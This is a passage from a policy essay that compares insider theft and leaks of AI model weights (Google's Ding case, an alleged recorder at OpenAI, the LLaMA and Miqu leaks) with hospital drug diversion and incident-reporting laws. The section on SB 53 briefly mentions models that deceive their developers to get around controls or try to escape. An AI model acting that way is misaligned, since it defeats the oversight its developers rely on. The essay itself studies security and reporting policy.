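The authorities arrested Ding on 6 March 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced four counts of trade-secret theft and mentioned more than 500 files. The case grew before trial, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

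On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven of Ding's espionage convictions but let the seven theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison. The sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). By 19 October Ding was appealing and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

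His lawyers argued that he had copied notes to help him remember his work and that prosecutors had no evidence he meant to use the documents for his start-up, The Wire China reports. They later asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

These arguments matter for sentencing but offer a security team little reassurance. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft still went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with unusually good monitoring, and a better-organised thief could have gone undetected for longer.

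### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer. No court has tried the allegations against him. He faces one count under the federal Wiretap Act, with a maximum sentence of five years.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the complaint. About six weeks before the device appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. Only executives and their assistants could book the room where staff later found the device.

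According to Gioino, corridor cameras recorded Alfozan near that room on ten days in September. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports about half a dozen occasions. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked for help building an audio recorder. Prosecutors haven't charged her. They allege that Alfozan hid the device behind the room's television on or about 28 September, when cameras recorded him nearby for more than four hours in the afternoon.

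Staff found the device behind the television on 30 September, though it isn't clear what made them look there. The room had no camera, so OpenAI had to work backwards from the device and corridor footage. The company says it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify the employee, and then referred the matter to the FBI.

By 5 October the room had a camera. That afternoon, according to the complaint, it recorded Alfozan checking behind the television. He left a bag in a printer room the same day. Security staff found his identification and a second recording board in it, and removed the board. When he later sent the company a list of items missing from the bag, the board wasn't on it. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, nine days after staff found the first device.

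If the allegations are true, the device was in place for about two days. Nobody has established that it recorded a conversation, because OpenAI couldn't recover or decrypt any files from its memory card. The company also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October after finding a "significant" risk that he wouldn't appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion stating that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that he was wrong to presume their investigation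 was complete. By 3 December they were asking a judge to revoke the bond, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

Tighter access to weights would not stop a recorder in a meeting room from capturing the research know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found so hard to isolate. The useful evidence came from cameras and a search of the building. OpenAI hadn't told Gioino whether the questions about meeting rooms had raised any alert before staff found the device. The questions may well have seemed harmless, since people who work in large offices often ask where the meeting rooms are.

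### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that barred commercial use. By 3 March, about a week later, somebody had posted a link to download the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

At two bytes per parameter, the four models total about 236 GB, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The recipients were supposed to download this much data, so Meta had no reason to treat the transfer as suspicious. Any later copying happened on other people's computers, where Meta had no logs.

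Whoever leaked Meta's model was probably an approved recipient, though in its public statement Meta said only that some people had tried to get around its approval process. Nobody seems to have publicly identified the leaker. The recipients seem to have received identical files, in which case nothing in the leaked copy could have identified whose it was.

The Mistral leak began on 28 January 2024, when an anonymous account posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model available only through the company's servers. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that Miqu was an old Mistral model, retrained from Meta's Llama 2. He blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers".

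Mensch said the leaked version was quantised, meaning compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits. At five bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 44 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits. He also said it was watermarked, but didn't explain how the watermark worked or whether it had led Mistral to the customer.

These leaks resemble diversion by a courier or an outside pharmacy more than theft from a ward. In each case, the company had chosen to hand over the whole model and then depended on another organisation's controls. Developers that let partners run their models on the partners' own machines take a similar risk.

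### Marking each recipient's copy

Meta could have made the leaked LLaMA files traceable by watermarking each recipient's copy with a different pattern and keeping a private list of who received which. If a copy turned up in public, the company could have read the pattern and looked up the recipient.

The pattern has to be long enough to make false matches unlikely. Suppose 10,000 researchers receive a model. Fourteen bits would give each a different pattern, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. But if later changes to the model scrambled those bits at random, the result would match some innocent researcher's pattern 61 per cent of the time (10,000 ÷ 16,384). With 40 bits, the chance of a false match falls to about one in 100 million.

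Even a longer pattern can be lost in compression, which rounds the weights and can erase small changes, so the company needs to repeat the pattern across many weights and check that it survives. Two recipients could also compare their copies to see where the weights differ, which might help them damage the marks.

Even a perfect mark identifies only the copy, and several people may have access to it. If 30 engineers at a customer can open the file, Mistral could identify the customer from the mark but would still need the customer's logs to identify the engineer. The copy may also have leaked through a break-in, so the named recipient could be a victim.

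Marking probably works best as a deterrent. A researcher who knows that a leaked file will be traced to them has a good reason not to post it. Marking does much less to deter someone who plans to use the weights privately, since the company may never see that copy, or someone who expects to be living in another country by the time anyone checks.

### No recall for a leaked copy

A watermark can show a company where a copy of its model came from, but it gives the company no way to retrieve that copy. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, can use the number on each vial to recall a faulty batch, because most of the vials are still in stock somewhere.

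The 4chan link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also help supply it to others. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them. Such requests can make a model harder to find and discourage established companies from using it, but they don't delete copies people have already saved. If 1,000 people download a model and the developer persuades 99 per cent of them to delete it, ten people still have copies, and any one of them can supply everyone else.

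Mistral made little effort to contain the Miqu leak. Mensch commented on the page where the model appeared, suggesting that the poster might consider giving credit. People went on to build new models from the leaked one, and taking down the original would not have removed them.

A company can't update a leaked copy either. If it later finds that a model gives dangerous answers to some kind of question, it can correct only the version on its own servers. Newer models help the company more than the law does, because they make the leaked one less valuable. Mensch could joke about the leak partly because Miqu was already out of date, and Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor in July 2023. A company whose newest model leaked in its first week couldn't count on the model already being outdated.

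### Why they did it

Many hospital diverters steal because they are addicted, and colleagues may notice the addiction, as they did with the nurse at Erlanger. The motives in the AI cases vary more and are much harder for colleagues to notice.

Ding's motive looks like ambition and money. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria's finding that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge declined to infer that Ding had the same intent during the uploads, which had ended months earlier, so it remains uncertain what Ding wanted when he began. Thefts of model weights raise the same difficulty. Someone with an opioid addiction wants the drug that day, but an engineer could copy weights as a keepsake or as insurance against being fired, and think of a buyer a year later.

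The complaint against Alfozan doesn't say what he might have wanted any recordings for. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him for a job on an AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His lawyers dispute that he is a flight risk. Job offers from abroad are common among AI engineers and prove very little.

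Mensch attributed the Miqu leak to enthusiasm, and whoever posted LLaMA may have thought that everyone should have it. Such people make no money from a leak and may not think of it as theft. Screening for debt or addiction would probably miss them. A company might do better to explain why the weights are secret and give people who disagree a way to argue their case.

Motive also affects how soon a company finds out. Meta and Mistral learned of their leaks within days because people who want to share a model publish it. A thief who wants to profit keeps quiet, and Google took 19 months to learn the extent of Ding's uploads. By then he had introduced himself at an investor conference as the head of a rival company. A thief who sold weights to a single buyer wouldn't need publicity, so the public cases may not be typical.

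### Weeks of preparation

Copying a terabyte or hiding a recorder can take minutes, but the preparation often takes longer. The complaint against Alfozan alleges that he asked about meeting rooms six weeks before hiding the device. A weight thief might also spend weeks finding out where the files are stored, asking for extra permissions or arranging a new job.

Each of these steps is usually innocent, so a company would have to look for combinations. Suppose that in a given month 10 per cent of 2,000 employees ask about meeting rooms and 5 per cent spend a lot of time near an executive room they can't book. If the two were unrelated, ten people would do both. The real number would be higher, because people who work near the room have reason to do both. An investigator would still need other evidence before treating anyone as a suspect.

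Some thieves need little preparation. An approved LLaMA recipient already had the files and only had to share them. An engineer with standing permission to copy weights is in much the same position, which is a strong argument for making such permissions expire.

The table shows when various controls could first have helped in each case. It relies on hindsight and assumes the allegations against Alfozan are true.

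| Case | Control | Earliest useful moment | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Alerts that recognise copied text in a new format | May 2022, at the first upload | Could have stopped most of the theft, at the cost of more false alarms |
| Ding | Independent checks for outside jobs | June 2022 at the earliest, more realistically when he met investors that winter | Could have prompted a search of his uploads |
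| Ding | Audit of all past uploads after the first alert | 8 December 2023 | Would have revealed the theft three weeks sooner, before he downloaded the files |
| OpenAI device | Combined review of room queries and corridor footage | September 2026 | Might have raised a question, but weak evidence on its own |
| OpenAI device | A lock or camera on the executive room | The first unauthorised entry | Could have prevented the device or identified who hid it at once |
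| LLaMA | Access through Meta's servers instead of a download | Before release in February 2023 | Would have prevented this kind of leak, but limited what researchers could do |
| LLaMA | A different mark in each copy | March 2023, after the leak | Could have traced the recipient and perhaps deterred the leak |
| Miqu | Access through Mistral's servers, or hardware that keeps the weights unreadable | Before the customer received the model | Could have prevented the leak if the customer accepted the limits |
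| Miqu | The watermark that Mensch mentioned | January 2024, after the leak | May have helped identify the customer, but couldn't bring the model back |

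## Two hospital failures and the duty to report losses

OpenAI took its evidence about the hidden recorder to the FBI, but hospitals that catch a thief have sometimes told almost no one. David Kwiatkowski, a radiology technician, stole fentanyl in at least eight US states, and several hospitals dismissed him or let him leave without warning the next hospital.

### The infections that exposed a thief

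Kwiatkowski worked in Michigan hospitals from 2003 to 2007 and then became a "traveler", a worker whom staffing agencies place in a series of hospitals, typically for 13 weeks each. He had no authority to handle fentanyl, but he worked in rooms where nurses had it ready for patients. According to DEA's *Former Employee Of Exeter Hospital Sentenced In Connection With Widespread Hepatitis C* (2013), he injected himself with patients' fentanyl and replaced it with used syringes he had refilled with salt water. By June 2010 he knew that he had hepatitis C, a bloodborne virus that can seriously damage the liver. He kept stealing fentanyl this way, so some patients received contaminated salt water instead of a painkiller.

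In May 2012, health officials in New Hampshire learned of four new hepatitis C infections at Exeter Hospital. *Large Outbreak of Hepatitis C Virus Associated With Drug Diversion* (2018) reports that three were patients of the cardiac catheterisation laboratory, where doctors examine the heart through thin tubes, and the fourth was a technician there. Genetic analysis showed that the four infections had a common source. Officials eventually found the same strain in 32 of the laboratory's 1,074 patients, or about 3 per cent.

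They then traced Kwiatkowski's earlier jobs. More than 12,000 people were advised to get tested, and the tests found six infected patients at Hays Medical Center in Kansas, six at Johns Hopkins Hospital and one at a veterans' hospital in Baltimore. That brought the total to 45 infected patients, plus one person close to an Exeter patient. The infection contributed to the death of an elderly patient in Kansas. A federal judge sentenced Kwiatkowski to 39 years in prison in December 2013, and HHS OIG's *Former Exeter Hospital Employee's Request for Compassionate Release From 39-Year Sentence Denied* (2021) records his failed request for early release.

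A stock count could easily miss this kind of theft, because the number of syringes stays the same. A dispensing cabinet also couldn't protect a syringe once a nurse had taken it out. Surveyors who later watched Exeter staff prepare for a procedure saw a nurse leave drugs unattended while putting on a lead apron. They thought this gave a thief enough time to make a swap.

Other records did point to Kwiatkowski once investigators knew where to look. They found gaps in drug controls, heavier use of fentanyl in the infected patients' procedures, and key-card entries that placed him in the building on the days he passed on the virus. The heavier use may partly reflect extra doses for patients who were still in pain after receiving saline instead of fentanyl.

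Infections have exposed other diverters. *Hepatitis C Virus Potentially Transmitted by Opioid Drug Diversion from a Nurse* (Njuguna, Stinson and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital in Washington State where two infected patients led investigators to a nurse. The nurse had been opening the drug cabinet more often than colleagues, so the log already contained a warning. In southern Germany, an anaesthetist probably infected at least 51 patients, according to *A healthcare-associated outbreak of hepatitis C virus infections*. Health officials there also started their investigation from a few new diagnoses.

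Copying model weights makes nobody ill, so an AI company can't rely on this kind of late warning.

### What earlier employers knew

The Maryland Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Public Health Vulnerability Review* (2013) reconstructs Kwiatkowski's career from subpoenaed records and interviews. By the time he started at Exeter in April 2011, at least five hospitals had seen serious warning signs.

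| Hospital | Warning sign | What others learned |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, December 2006 | The hospital suspended him over suspected diversion, and he quit | Maryland's licensing board never heard of it |
| UPMC Presbyterian, Pittsburgh, May 2008 | A colleague reportedly saw him hide a fentanyl syringe in his clothes, and he reportedly tested positive | His agency heard that the dismissal concerned "narcotics", but placed him again six months later |
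| Southern Maryland Hospital, February 2009 | He falsified time records and forged a supervisor's signature | He hid the dismissal from the board, which renewed his licence that July |
| A Maryland hospital the review doesn't name | Fentanyl went missing, and a manager believed he was searching waste containers for drugs | The same manager told an agency he was "very professional and worked very hard" |
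| Arizona Heart Hospital, April 2010 | A colleague found him unresponsive near a syringe labelled fentanyl | His agency told another agency that it wouldn't rehire him, but that agency placed him in Kansas |

All 45 patients caught the virus after he left the Pittsburgh hospital, 38 of them after he left the one in Arizona. Telling his next employer what the Pittsburgh hospital had found might have prevented all of these infections.

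The Arizona warning reached the next agency, Medical Solutions. A placement specialist there emailed a superior that the previous agency had listed him as "non rehirable" and asked for approval to place him. The superior approved the placement 35 minutes later, and the agency's records contain no sign that anyone asked why he was listed that way or told the hospital in Kansas. Hospitals pay agencies only for successful placements, so an agency loses money if its questions stop one.

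Hospitals kept quiet for a different reason: administrators told the Maryland reviewers that they feared defamation suits, so they normally confirmed only that someone had worked for them and when. Maryland had passed a law 17 years earlier to protect employers who give honest references. Under that law, an employee who sues has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the employer acted with malice or made false statements knowingly or recklessly. No one the reviewers interviewed knew the law existed.

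The reviewers heard of hospital staff anonymously calling other hospitals to tell them to "watch out" for Kwiatkowski, with no details. Such a call gives a manager too little to act on, and would be just as harmful if the person named were innocent. Kwiatkowski's colleagues at Exeter raised "significant concerns", but the hospital didn't test him for drugs, according to AuntMinnie's *NH report slams Exeter Hospital procedures in hepatitis C outbreak*.

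### What licensing boards missed

Licensing boards can bar someone from a whole profession in a state, which no single employer can do. But they need accurate information, and in this case they got much of their information from Kwiatkowski himself.

The Maryland Board of Physicians asked applicants whether any healthcare employer had disciplined or dismissed them. He falsely answered no in both 2008 and 2009. The board's policy was to contact an employer only if the applicant answered yes, so nobody called his former employers in Michigan or Pittsburgh. The equivalent of one and a half full-time employees handled these applications and spent about 20 minutes on a typical one. Applicants also had to list their past employers, but staff didn't have time to contact those employers.

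Arizona's board acted at once on the agency's report, and Kwiatkowski gave up his licence there. The agency also reported him to the American Registry of Radiologic Technologists, whose certificate most states relied on. He wrote to the registry that he had simply passed out at work, that a drug test had been negative and that he still held his Arizona licence. The registry didn't obtain his letter surrendering the licence or the colleague's statement about the syringe. In January 2011 it decided to take no action, and three months later he started at Exeter.

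In 2013, hospitals had to report dismissals of doctors and dentists to a national database of disciplinary actions. The database couldn't accept a report that a hospital had dismissed a radiographer, because radiographers don't hold the formal hospital privileges that doctors do. As a result, it didn't help with a radiographer who kept changing states, when it should have.

AI engineers don't need a licence, so when a developer dismisses an engineer for copying weights, there is no licence to revoke and no professional board to inform. The developer can still inform the police, a regulator or the engineer's next employer.

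### The duty to tell the DEA

US hospitals must notify their local DEA office in writing within one business day of discovering a theft or significant loss of any controlled drug. They must also file Form 106, a fuller account, through the DEA's website within 45 days of the discovery. The current rule is *Other security controls for practitioners* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

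The DEA's *Reporting Theft or Significant Loss of Controlled Substances* (2023) explains why the agency kept both steps. The quick notice lets the DEA act while the evidence is fresh, and the form gives the hospital time to investigate. The DEA first proposed a 15-day deadline for the form but extended it after most commenters objected that it was too short.

The rule doesn't depend on whether patients were harmed, so a hospital must report a theft even if every patient got the right dose. If the hospital can't explain a loss, it must judge whether the loss is "significant". Relevant factors include how much is missing, which drug it is, whether particular people had access and whether losses form a pattern. Repeated small losses can add up to a significant one. The DEA refused to set a fixed threshold because a loss that is normal for a manufacturer might be alarming in a clinic.

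It hasn't defined "discovery" either, and acknowledges that people discover a loss in stages. Suppose a nurse finds a vial missing on Monday morning, and the hospital's leaders take the full 72 hours that ASHP allows to resolve the discrepancy. The notice is due on Tuesday if discovery means the nurse's count, but not until Friday if it means the end of the inquiry.

These ambiguities make it easier for a hospital not to report a loss. No Maryland hospital reported a significant loss during Kwiatkowski's time there, even though fentanyl had gone missing at one of them. Local DEA officials told the reviewers that they had to concentrate on larger thefts. The agency received 37,047 Form 106 reports in 2018, about 100 a day, so a report of a few missing vials was unlikely to bring an agent to the hospital.

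Patients infected in Kansas sued the Pittsburgh hospital for not reporting to the DEA. When the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided *Walters v. Univ. of Pittsburgh Med. Ctr.* in 2018, it had to assume that the patients' account was true. By that account, staff found three empty fentanyl syringes on Kwiatkowski and barred him from the hospital, but didn't notify the DEA. He went on to work at seven more hospitals in three states before reaching Kansas.

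The court held that the hospital had a legal duty to report him, and that this duty could support the patients' claims. The hospital's staff could have foreseen that an addicted worker would do the same thing elsewhere. A report might also have led to a conviction, and federal rules forbid hospitals from giving access to controlled drugs to anyone convicted of a drug-related felony. That ban depends on a conviction rather than on a former manager's willingness to write a bad reference.

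The court didn't extend the duty to his staffing agency, Maxim, because the federal rule doesn't cover agencies and a general duty to tell "law enforcement" would be too vague. It also didn't decide whether the hospital had broken its duty. The hospital says it promptly told Pennsylvania's attorney general, whose office opened an investigation. If so, a report to one authority didn't stop him from starting work in Baltimore the following month.

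### Massachusetts General Hospital

Kwiatkowski mostly stole drugs that other people had taken out of storage. At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, two nurses stole nearly 16,000 pills, mostly oxycodone, directly from the dispensing cabinets. The hospital reported the thefts to the DEA, which began investigating in 2013. In September 2015 the hospital agreed to pay $2.3 million, then the largest settlement of its kind, according to *MGH to Pay $2.3 Million to Resolve Drug Diversion Allegations* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts.

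One nurse stole 14,492 of the pills and went undetected for a year, according to *Massachusetts General Hospital to pay record settlement over drug thefts* in Becker's Hospital Review. If she stole them all in that year, she averaged about 40 a day. A monthly comparison with other nurses should have caught that if someone had made one and acted on it. Colleagues sometimes thought she looked high, and saw her fall asleep at work.

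The thefts were only part of the problem. DEA auditors found:

- discrepancies of more than 20,000 pills between the counts and the records;
- missing or incomplete inventories;
- hundreds of missing drug records.

With so many records missing, the hospital probably couldn't tell how much of the discrepancy was theft. It then disclosed further failures itself. Several nurses had diverted drugs for years, a children's nurse had injected himself with hydromorphone at work, and staff had sometimes taken controlled drugs to lunch.

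The hospital agreed to set up a diversion team with a full-time compliance officer and to train everyone with access to controlled drugs, including on how to recognise addiction. Supervisors would monitor staff more closely, and outside auditors would check the hospital every year. Staff would have to use fingerprints to open the cabinets. Most of these changes assign specific people to read records the cabinets already produced.

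The settlement may also have discouraged other hospitals from reporting losses. Massachusetts General reported the thefts, cooperated and still paid $2.3 million. Another Massachusetts hospital company reported in 2018 that an employee had stolen nearly 18,000 doses. Regulators examined its records, and it later paid $1.9 million over record-keeping violations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Massachusetts system pays DOJ $1.9M after employee theft reveals drug inventory inaccuracies*. A manager who knows that a report could lead to an audit has a reason to call a loss insignificant.

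Regulators can weaken that incentive by penalizing a promptly reported loss much less than a hidden one. The Boston hospital allegedly missed the one-day reporting deadline for both nurses, so it wasn't penalized simply for being honest. An AI company would also be tempted to hide a theft, since reporting stolen weights means admitting that its security failed.

### Stolen weights under AI laws

New laws require large AI developers to report some incidents, but the definitions matter more than the deadlines.

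California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights and their exfiltration, but only when this "results in death or bodily injury". On that wording, an engineer could steal a complete copy of a leading model and the company wouldn't have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury.

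Even then, the company would need to know that the stolen copy had played a part. Suppose an engineer steals weights in March and a buyer uses them in November for an attack that injures people. The company can't see what the buyer asked the model, so it may never connect the two events. The rule therefore wouldn't trigger a warning soon after the theft, when it would be most useful because investigators might still find the thief and the copy.

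SB 53 has no injury test for incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California may therefore require a report when a model tries to escape, but not when an employee steals the same model and no injury results.

New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered weight thefts that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Later amendments brought the law close to California's wording, including the injury test for stolen weights. New York will therefore get reports sooner than California, but it probably won't learn of more thefts.

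The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about theft. It gives developers five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights. Developers then file updates and a final report, much as a hospital follows its first notice with Form 106. This separate deadline for breaches would have little purpose if a theft had to cause further harm to count, although a company might argue that it does, because the underlying EU law defines a serious incident by harms such as death or damage to property. The code is voluntary, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

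| Rule | First deadline | Report required if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| DEA rule for controlled drugs | One business day | Yes, for theft or a significant loss |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | No, for theft of weights alone |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Apparently not, as amended |
| EU code of practice | Five days | Yes, on the most natural reading |

Illinois will require independent audits of large developers every year from 2028. An auditor might find a theft that the company had missed or kept quiet, as the DEA's auditors found missing pills in Boston. But with only one audit a year, the auditor could find it months after the weights were stolen.

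California and New York could close most of this gap by removing the injury test for weights. They could also borrow the DEA's idea of significance, so that companies wouldn't have to report every unexplained gigabyte. Companies would have to report every confirmed theft, but an unexplained transfer only if it was large compared with the model, came from a machine that held weights, or formed part of a pattern. Few companies train leading models, so a regulator could read every report, which the DEA can hardly do with 37,000 a year. The regulator might also notice that the same contractor had worked at two companies with similar losses.

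### Warnings about departing staff

A regulator may take months to act, but a suspected thief can start a new job within weeks. The Kwiatkowski case is strong evidence that employers should sometimes warn each other directly. The Maryland reviewers recommended that the state consider requiring healthcare employers to disclose concerns about patient safety when another employer asks for a reference.

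The benefit would probably be smaller for model weights. Kwiatkowski needed a hospital job to keep stealing fentanyl, whereas someone who has copied a model can sell it without working for an AI company again. A reference wouldn't have stopped Linwei Ding either, because he left Google to run his own start-up. Warnings would help mainly with someone who tried to take weights, lost the job and then applied to a rival that would give them access to its weights.

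The harm to innocent people could be greater in AI than in hospitals. Thousands of US hospitals employ radiographers, but only a handful of companies train the largest models, so a negative report from one could end a researcher's career in the field. Those companies also compete for the same people and have a commercial reason to make a departing researcher look risky, while short-staffed hospitals have less reason to do this to their own staff. A company could also label someone a security problem, perhaps sincerely, for making a safety complaint that involved showing documents to an outsider.

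A shared list of suspects would make all this worse. In the earlier example of a company with 2,000 staff, the detector flagged about 82 innocent employees for one thief, and listing everyone it flagged would harm all the innocent ones. If rival companies agreed not to hire anyone on the list, they might also break competition law.

Even an investigated case can be unclear. After Pittsburgh, Maxim ran its own drug tests on Kwiatkowski, which reportedly came back negative, and concluded that the hospital's allegations were "unsubstantiated". A later negative test doesn't explain syringes in someone's clothes. But a new employer who heard only about the two test results could reasonably have given him the benefit of the doubt, so a useful warning has to include the evidence.

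It therefore makes sense for AI companies to answer when a prospective employer asks whether an investigation found that a person took, or tried to take, protected files. The answer should describe what investigators found and leave out suspicions, opinions and any complaints the person made about the company. The person should see the answer before the company sends it and be able to add a reply. Someone outside the team that wants to keep or punish the person should approve the answer.

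Legal protection for honest references would help, but Maryland's experience suggests that a law achieves little if managers haven't heard of it. Companies would have to train the people who give references, and tell new staff what a future employer could learn about them.

They should also report a confirmed theft to an authority that keeps its own record of the report. When Maryland's reviewers subpoenaed Maxim's files on Kwiatkowski, the agency produced an email dated 2009 in which the state's licensing board appeared to thank it for reporting him. The reviewers spent months asking why the board had done nothing. In February 2013 Maxim's lawyer admitted that the email was fake. The company blamed a former regional director, who it said had written the email after Kwiatkowski's arrest.
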